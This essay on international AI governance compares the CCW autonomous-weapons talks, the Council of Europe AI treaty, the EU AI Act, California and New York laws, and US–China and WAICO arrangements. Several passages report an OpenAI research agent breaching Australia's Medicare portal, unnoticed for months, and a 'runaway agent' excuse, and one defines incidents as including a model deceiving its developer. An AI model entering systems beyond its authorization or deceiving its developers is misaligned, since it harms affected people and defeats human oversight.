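Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and need no adaptation. This is a serious legal argument, since those laws forbid attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that an army cannot comply with them if it cannot predict what its weapon will hit. The United States also opposed a treaty and proposed a five-year process to draft non-binding guidelines. Because Russia objected to the end, we can't tell whether the United States would have blocked the stronger text on its own.

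The same thing happened on a smaller scale in September, when the expert group had 30 hours of meetings to finish its report. An observer from a Korean peace group describes the session in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The draft's call for "human judgment and control" was changed to "control and human judgment". Egypt's delegate warned that with control first, a government might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted the original order, but the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted the new one, and it stayed.

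After days of pressing, Ireland and Norway won a concession, a sentence requiring people to judge what the laws of war demand and to act on that judgment, however they exercise control. The consensus rule gives every delegation some leverage, but delegations content to end the talks without an agreement have the most.

### Blocking the agenda

Russia has also used the consensus rule against the forum's procedures. The EU attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (2026), Russia demanded that observers, including campaign groups, speak only in one slot at the end of the day and only in a "non-politicised manner". Under these terms, the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach.

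The dispute is several years old. The parties held their 2023 and 2024 annual meetings informally because Russia would not accept the usual role for observers, and the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. In the week before the 2026 review conference, two meetings on the existing protocols about mines and explosive remnants of war ended without an agreed agenda. The parties then spent the first day of the review conference on the same argument, and never carried out the formal review of the convention that the conference was meant to provide.

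The United States, Britain and the EU's members all opposed Russia's terms. Russia had American support on the treaty, but it held up the conference over procedure despite opposition from nearly every other military power present.

### The arithmetic of consensus

Size alone can make consensus difficult. Suppose each party accepts a proposal with probability *p*, and each decides independently. The chance that all *n* parties accept is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If every party is 99% likely to accept, then:

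- with 29 parties, the number that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, 0.99²⁹ ≈ 75%
- with 128 parties, the number in the CCW, 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

For consensus among 128 parties to have an even chance, each party would have to be about 99.5% likely to accept. At that likelihood, we would expect about 127 to accept, so a two-thirds vote, which needs only 86, would practically never fail. Even if each party were only 75% likely to accept, a two-thirds vote would pass about 98% of the time, while consensus would have essentially no chance.

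The model exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, because allied governments coordinate rather than decide independently. If the 128 parties acted as 20 blocs, each making a single decision, the 28% would rise to 82%.

It also assumes all members are equally reluctant, whereas in Geneva the reluctance is concentrated in a few governments. The chance of consensus cannot exceed the chance that the least willing member accepts. If Russia has a 5% chance of accepting a treaty mandate, the forum has at most a 5% chance of adopting one, whether it has 29 members or 128.

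Governments also consider what others are doing when they decide whether to object. A government that doesn't want to object alone may do so alongside an ally, or may stay silent because another government is already taking the blame.

The model's biggest weakness is that it treats the proposal as fixed. In November the parties reached consensus by rewriting the text until nobody objected. Counting how often a consensus body fails to decide will therefore understate the harm the rule does, most of which comes from what the decisions leave out.

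### What the rule protects

Defenders of consensus say it keeps the governments that have the weapons in the talks. Thöni called it a big step that the major military powers had agreed to work towards an instrument at all, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) lists China, India, Israel, the United States, France and Britain among the governments that called the CCW the right or most appropriate forum for the subject. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (Anews, 2021) reports diplomats' warning that a ban would be of little use if dozens of countries joined it but made no such weapons.

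In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes. It probably helped that no army had come to rely on them. Armies relied less on autonomous weapons in 2014 than they do now. Activists report that drones able to choose their own targets have already appeared in some conflicts. If governments become less willing to give up a weapon as they invest in it, slow talks also make agreement harder to reach.

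Brazil accepts that having all the major players present is an advantage, but says it should not become an excuse for indefinite delay. After twelve years of talks with the military powers, the other parties have a list of elements and a mandate to keep working on it. The list has some value because governments could use it as a starting point elsewhere.

The defence also leaves Russia's veto hard to explain. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have avoided new obligations by letting the others write one and staying out. The veto prevents the others from creating a rule that governments, arms buyers and the public could hold against Russia. If a treaty without the military powers would change nothing, those powers would have little reason to spend a night blocking the first step towards one.

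### When states left a blocked forum

Governments have taken a stalled arms negotiation elsewhere several times. Three treaties give some idea of what they gained.

| Treaty | Where the talks stalled | How supporters finished | States that joined | Notable states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | CCW | A separate process, from Canada's proposal to signature in 14 months | About 160 remain | US, Russia, China, India |
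| Cluster munitions, 2008 | CCW | A separate process led by Norway, with a text after 15 months | About 110 | US, Russia, China, India, Brazil |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | A UN conference that required consensus | A General Assembly vote of 154 to 3 | More than 110 | US, Russia, India |

Leaving the CCW was certainly faster. The landmine and cluster munition negotiators also allowed for a two-thirds vote, so a single state's objection could not block the text. In 1997 the United States asked for exceptions to the landmine ban, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other states refused, and the United States stayed out. Under the CCW's consensus rule, they would have had to accept the exceptions or go without an agreed text.

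The behavior of states that did not join the landmine treaty is a harder test of its influence. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying antipersonnel mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. This fits the idea that a treaty can stigmatize a weapon even for states that reject the treaty, though the American military may also have had less use for mines. In 2024, however, the United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty.

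Russia shows far fewer signs of restraint. Varella reports that the EU condemned Russia's use of antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine. Ukraine has also used cluster munitions, including American ones, and Russia, Ukraine and the United States are all outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions convention. The five are only about 3% of the landmine treaty's membership, but they border Russia and have more reason than most to expect a war with a state outside the treaty. The treaty has still spared a lot of people, since its parties have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But a ban that holds only until a member feels threatened is a less reassuring model for weapons that armies want mainly for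 wars between major powers.

The Arms Trade Treaty differed because none of the states blocking it was a leading arms exporter. Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped the consensus conference in March 2013, and within a week supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly. The treaty lost little by going ahead without the three. The United States voted in favour and signed, but never ratified, and President Trump disowned the signature in 2019. China abstained in 2013 but joined seven years later, so governments that stay out at first may still join later. But membership alone guarantees little. Britain and France, both parties, kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

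For autonomous weapons, the states that object are among the leading developers, so the landmine treaty is the closer precedent. A breakaway treaty could still be worth having because the technology is getting cheaper and many armies will buy it instead of developing it. A treaty could restrict those buyers and their suppliers. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March 2026 that some countries might take this route if the CCW failed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). States could also negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, where the October vote suggests that a majority would at least consider it.

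The same approach would do much less for frontier AI. More than a hundred countries could give up landmines, and each army that did removed some of the danger. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would cover few developers. Its members would have to rely on market access, and they would face the same difficulties as the Paris Call's signatories.

### Between a veto and a walkout

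A forum could require consensus for substantive decisions and settle procedural ones by majority vote. That rule would have ended the argument about observers on the first morning, since so few governments supported Russia's terms. It might not have saved the treaty mandate, because Russia would have called a decision to open negotiations substantive. The UN Security Council, where the veto does not apply to procedural votes, has had disputes over which questions are procedural, so the forum's founding rules would need to list those questions.

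"Consensus minus one" allows a decision to pass over a single objection. In the model above, with 128 parties that are each 99% likely to accept, it raises the chance of success from 28% to 63%. The real gain would usually be smaller, because objections tend to come from more than one state. Both Russia and the United States opposed the treaty mandate, so tolerating one objection would not have been enough. The best-known use of the rule was to act against one member rather than to write new rules for all of them. In 1992 the forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted it for members that grossly violated their commitments, and used it to suspend Yugoslavia.

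Allowing a vote after a deadline changes the bargaining more. Delegates seek consensus until a set date, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. An objector can no longer protect the status quo by waiting, so it has a reason to offer amendments that others could accept. The majority also has a reason to listen if it wants the objector to join. The UN conference on the law of the sea used a roughly similar rule, under which it could vote only after exhausting its efforts at consensus. It adopted the treaty in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against the treaty and has never joined, but it follows most of the rules. However, a majority that is sure of its votes might stop bargaining too early and produce a treaty that important states ignore.

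Other treaties avoid the problem with tacit acceptance or weighted majorities, but members must first agree to those rules. At the CCW, changing the consensus practice would itself need consensus.

The convention has one way around a refusal to negotiate. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65, and in August it counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start negotiations, but one delegation could still block the result.

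## The Council of Europe treaty and the route from voluntary pledges to law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States had no vote in the negotiations and no veto like the one that let Russia weaken a text in Geneva. It still won the concession it most wanted, because the other governments hoped it would join. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and more than two years later it is still not in force.

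### What the treaty requires

The treaty places duties on governments and none directly on companies (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, someone who loses a welfare benefit because of an AI system's assessment should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority. Governments must also have rules for assessing and reducing risks throughout a system's life, including testing before first use "where appropriate". They must consider whether some uses need a ban, but each government decides that for itself.

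The word "maintain" makes these duties lighter than they look. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that existing laws may be enough and that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights obligations.

The treaty's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. According to the explanatory report, those other measures can be voluntary, so a government could meet a binding duty by pointing to a voluntary pledge.

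Three exemptions narrow the treaty further. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international law. National defence is entirely outside the treaty. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption matters for the incidents of 2026 because OpenAI's research team was running the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the treaty covered that test. Even where the exemption applies, governments must exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research. Australia took part in the negotiations but has not signed, so it would not have benefited from this duty.

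Each government must give an independent national body the power to oversee compliance, and must report within two years of joining on what it has done. The reports go to the conference of the parties, a standing body of the governments that have joined. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding, and neither it nor any court can fine a government for breaking the rules. The conference has no fixed calendar, which is useful for a fast-moving subject. The Council of Europe's secretary general can convene it whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties ask.

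Changing the treaty is much harder. The Committee of Ministers, where all 46 member governments sit, has to approve an amendment, and then every party has to accept it. A party that never replies can therefore block an amendment. The parties could add a separate protocol instead, but it would bind only the governments that joined it.

### Why it is not in force

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if the four missing ratifications had arrived on 24 October, the treaty would not have taken effect until 1 February 2027, so it can't be in force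 at the end of 2026.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries are unlikely to ratify separately, because they decided in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the Union should become a party. That leaves the 19 members outside the EU, three of which must ratify before the treaty can take effect. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

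Some of the delay is routine. Ratification can require consultation between ministries and new domestic rules as well as a vote in parliament, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments may also hesitate because ratification would start the work of the conference of the parties, which could develop shared expectations that they would then have to meet.

Voting rights in the conference are another open question. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If the treaty started with the EU and four other parties, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes, or 87%. If all 21 signatories ratified, it would still have 57%. The conference must adopt its rules by consensus, so any other party could block this arrangement. If that happened, the EU's fallback would be for its member states to join individually.

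### What the concessions bought

The treaty's first public draft, from June 2022, applied to AI activities by both public and private bodies. It also gave people specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the drafts and finds that the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights disappeared in July 2023.

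Governments then argued about how far the treaty should apply to companies. The EU wanted it to cover them by default, with a right for governments to opt out. The United States wanted companies excluded unless a government opted in. The talks stalled in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Britain had a vote as a member state, but the other four were observers whose only real leverage was the threat not to sign.

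*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with participants. Congress had passed no law letting the Biden administration regulate private uses of AI, so the administration could promise only what it already had the authority to do. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, could give way because the EU's AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway. Many EU governments also preferred a flexible treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. The result was close to the American position, although the Commission secured the requirement that each government declare how it would deal with companies.

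The two sides took the opposite positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join while exempting their security services. EU countries insisted on leaving it out, as they had in the AI Act, and the Americans gave way. Each side thus got the subject on which it least wanted outside rules left out of the treaty.

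The companies' behavior is a good indication of how little the final text would require of them. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies in the plenary sessions, but Hoxtell reports that company attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. Campaign groups kept pressing for stricter rules. Governments had shut both the companies and the campaigners out of the drafting sessions.

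No one can fully prove who removed what from the treaty. The Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, as Stoyanova found when requesting them, and Hoxtell's interviewees are anonymous. But the public drafts show that the treaty's content shrank, and the two accounts are consistent with each other.

The United States, Britain and Israel, which had all asked for concessions, signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan, which had asked for them too, followed in February 2025. None of the five has ratified. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* had already doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty. The negotiators gave up content to get these signatures, which have not yet led to membership. An opt-out treaty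 might have had fewer signatories, but Norway and the EU, which have chosen to apply the principles to companies, would probably have joined it anyway.

The concessions could still prove worthwhile. Hoxtell notes that the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime also relied on broad principles and has remained relevant for more than two decades, including outside Europe. A committee of PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, regretted the unequal treatment of companies but hoped that reporting and peer pressure would strengthen the treaty over time. Reporting and peer pressure both depend on the conference of the parties, which can't meet until the treaty is in force.

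### A thin duty or a precise pledge?

A legally binding obligation is not necessarily more demanding than a voluntary one. The treaty's duty on risk is legally binding, but a government would find it hard to break because it decides for itself what testing is appropriate. At Seoul, companies pledged not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. That pledge has no legal force, but it covers a specific decision, so an outsider could in principle check whether a company kept it.

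In an analysis reported by Portfolio, the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments that sign it gain a reputation for supporting human rights, but the text is so broad that they do not have to change their own laws immediately. He thinks signing still matters because, under the law of treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose even before it ratifies.

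The best argument for a thin treaty is that courts can use it. Stoyanova suggests that its principles could guide the interpretation of human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it decides cases. Over ten or twenty years, judges could give a vague duty a quite specific meaning. They can't do this with a company pledge unless somebody writes it into a law or contract.

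This argument works better for some harms than for others. A person who loses a benefit can go to court, and judges have long experience of deciding whether an official treated someone fairly. But courts are poorly suited to deciding in advance whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A precise commitment with a named tester and a deadline is more useful for that than a general duty, even if the commitment starts out voluntary. The treaty's drafters were mostly thinking about the first kind of harm.

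So far, the most active part of the Council of Europe's work on AI is voluntary. The organization worked with Britain's Alan Turing Institute to develop HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights that any government can use without signing the treaty. Thirty countries took part in a training session in June 2025, before any country had ratified the treaty.

### From the Hiroshima code to statute

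Incident reporting is instead part of a voluntary code of conduct. The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima process in May 2023, and on 30 October they published the code for organizations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include assessing risks before and after release, publishing policies for managing them, and working towards sharing information on incidents. A company faces no penalty for ignoring the code. Since 2025 the OECD has published reports in which about twenty organizations describe how they apply it.

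By its 2025 summit in Canada, the G7 had shifted its focus. Its main AI statement was about prosperity, and the leaders mostly left out the safety of frontier models, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025). Within seven weeks of the summit, similar duties began to apply in the EU under the AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024.

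The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. Under the code, a developer should send its first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing the code is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still meet the duties and show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

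California and New York followed with laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The table shows how the same general idea varies between the texts.

| Text | What it requires on incidents | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Start |
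|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Governments exchange information on risks "as appropriate" | National oversight bodies | None set by the treaty | Not in force |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Developers work towards reporting and sharing | Nobody | None | October 2023 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Report without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
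| California's SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The penalties differ greatly. The EU could fine a company with annual sales of €20 billion up to €600 million. A $1 million fine in California would matter little to a company that size, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general might still embarrass it if it had broken its own published rules.

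Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay does not change the duties on frontier models, but it postpones much of what the Council of Europe treaty would mean for companies in Europe, because the EU has decided to carry out the treaty only through its own laws, mainly the AI Act.

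### How much of this is copying?

The clearest case of copying is the definition of an AI system. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the treaty's drafters took theirs from it, partly so that different countries' rules would use the same terms. Stoyanova notes that the AI Act's definition matches it. An organization that cannot bind any company thus largely settled which systems a binding treaty and a major law would cover.

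The evidence on incident reporting is weaker. The EU takes part in the G7, and its lawmakers agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models less than six weeks after the Hiroshima code came out, so the same officials could have carried ideas between the two. The original 2021 proposal for the AI Act also already included incident reporting for high-risk systems. It is safer to say that the code and the law developed together than that one caused the other.

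The influence of voluntary pledges is easier to see in California's law. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but it concluded that voluntary reporting was not consistent enough and made publication compulsory. New York's governor then negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to the Californian text and cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

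Copying an existing practice into law is politically easier, since a company can hardly call a duty impossible when it has publicly promised to do the same thing. But the law then tends to keep the promise's weaknesses. Under SB 53, a company still chooses its own risk thresholds, and the attorney general can punish it for departing from its framework but not for writing a lenient one.

Neither the EU's code nor California's law requires anyone to tell Australia about a breach like the one it suffered, which is another inherited weakness. The EU's code would call for the company to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model within five days of learning of it, far sooner than OpenAI's email. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so the loss of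 some health statistics might not count. Any report would go to an authority in Brussels or California.

### The need for a willing legislature

One objection is that this route works only where lawmakers already want to regulate. The EU had been preparing its AI Act since 2021. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so it did not need the G7 to interest it in regulation. Japan launched the Hiroshima process, but its own AI law of 2025 promotes research and use of the technology and contains no penalties. If a forum's text could create the political will to regulate, Japan is one of the first places we should expect to see it.

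The objection is mostly right about political will, but only a few legislatures need to act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California and want customers in Europe. Two willing legislatures can therefore reach most of the leading American developers, without the unanimous support that a treaty amendment or a CCW protocol would need. This route reaches Chinese developers only as far as they sell in those markets.

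Relying on so few legislatures also makes the rules easier to undo. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress can override those laws. The EU has already shown that it will postpone parts of its own law under pressure. A treaty with the same duties would give some protection against such reversals, but the Council of Europe's treaty does not contain them, and any party can leave it with about three months' notice.

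A forum can still help lawmakers who are willing to act but consider only their own country. California or the EU could add a duty to notify the government of any country where an incident does harm. They would need a shared definition of a serious incident and an up-to-date list of whom to contact, which a forum could provide but no single legislature can write for everyone else.

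## The US–China talks, the Shanghai organization and the question of membership

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. Almost all frontier developers are based in these two countries, so together they form the smallest group that could in principle deal with the most capable models. Each government also leads a larger group that excludes the other. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners in November. Comparing these groups makes it possible to check the common claim that small groups do better than large ones.

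### From Beijing to Shenzhen

China announced a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September the two governments had moved closer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held about eight hours of talks in New York, and Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington.

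Each side published its own account of that visit. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House listed the same two results but called the technology "super intelligence". It said both sides had agreed to use this term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text used "AI".

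The next meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But three days before the leaders met, the channel was not yet working, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior people, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

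Trump and Xi talked for an hour. The main result, as Bessent described it the next day, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne's Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither the incident channel nor an exchange of testing methods. The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

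A promise about military AI would limit what the two governments do, which few AI forums have achieved. But Bessent's wording contains two standards, one requiring humans to take part in every military decision and the other covering only major actions. A drone that picks its own target would break the first but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. On the day Trump and Xi met, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States was apparently willing to state the principle to China but unwilling to negotiate it into law with 127 other countries.

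Trump's remarks that week seem contradictory. At APEC he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). He may object more to rules from a global body than to rules he has agreed with Xi. If so, a two-country deal could contain terms the United States would refuse at the UN. We have no text yet that would confirm this.

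### What the incident channel leaves open

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who answers the line, or what each must tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in comments to AFP whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.

If the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead, any Chinese officials who noticed would have seen an intrusion from an American company. Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain, but only once it knew about the intrusion, and OpenAI did not notice the Australian breach until August. The White House accord also does not require companies to notify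 any government.

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would blame a runaway agent too. A convincing message would need evidence, such as the agent's logs, but the company would probably prefer to keep those private, and they might reveal how its models work. Agreeing in advance on what evidence to share could matter as much as agreeing on who answers the call.

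Many people compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The 1963 agreement reserved the link for a "time of emergency" without defining a nuclear incident, and it detailed the equipment, the cable route and who would run each end. A separate agreement in 1971 added a duty to report accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in The Tribune, argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. That is a fair warning, but the United States and China could also begin with staff and equipment and add definitions later. As of mid-November they had not finished arranging the staff and equipment, and they have less time to agree on definitions than the eight years Washington and Moscow took to add the reporting duty.

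China also might not answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a heroic assumption, given past practice" that the Chinese military would pick up the phone in a crisis. The AI channel has so far run through Bessent and He, who mainly handle trade, so the military's record may be a poor guide. But a channel that depends on two officials could lapse when either changes jobs.

### The Shanghai organization

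China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). More countries signed two weeks later, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, WAICO had 38 founding states, none of them from the G7 or the EU.

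Anna Sytnik, a member of an expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the agreement in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Интеллектуальное большинство*, 2026). Any state can join. Each member has one vote in a council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if members cannot agree. The only other permanent body is a secretariat in Shanghai. Members pay yearly contributions, and with the council's approval the organization can also take money from governments, companies and individuals, or earn it from joint projects.

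On paper, this decision rule is better than those of most AI forums. If all 38 founders finish joining, 26 votes would carry a decision, and no single member, including China, could block one. But China is the only member with leading frontier developers, and the others could not regulate those companies by outvoting it.

Sytnik, who is not hostile to the project, identifies several gaps in the agreement that could give China more influence than its one vote provides. The agreement doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor can provide or require a public register of donations. The council must consider regional balance when it chooses a chair and staff, but need not rotate the posts. The organization has no permanent body of independent scientists, even though it plans to help harmonize technical standards.

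Safety is among WAICO's official aims. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) refers to steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The main functions listed in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026) are more practical: common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source AI. None involves testing frontier models or reporting incidents. WAICO's mandate, like those of the UN panel and Dialogue, covers only civilian AI.

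Members have so far shown more interest in access to AI. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, Iran asked for affordable access to models and computing power and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official also urged action against military AI, which the organization has no mandate to discuss.

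It is not clear whether the founding agreement is in force. China was the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). The Russian site Klerk (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, 2026) gives 26 November as both the agreement's starting date and the date of the decree by which Russia accepted it, so the starting date may apply only to Russia.

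### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, four days before Trump met Xi, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. Pax Silica has grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

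In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, the signatories say they want to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology means anything essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would help hostile actors. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and plan working groups, including one on AI security and resilience.

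The declaration deals mainly with keeping AI technology away from rivals. It has no provision on what a developer must do before training or releasing a model. Preventing the theft of model weights also serves safety, because thieves could remove the safeguards. But the declaration would not have prevented any of the summer's incidents, in which American companies' own agents did the damage.

China objected immediately, with its foreign ministry saying it opposed closed and exclusive groupings and a state newspaper accusing the signatories of "building an exclusive small circle" (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). Bean reports that Pax Silica has also been criticized as non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and for leaving out Canada and Mexico.

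### Did the small groups do better?

One argument for a small group depends on where the developers are located. If two governments have authority over nearly all frontier companies, adding other governments makes agreement harder without bringing many more models under control. Small groups should also be faster, because fewer governments have to approve each sentence of an agreement.

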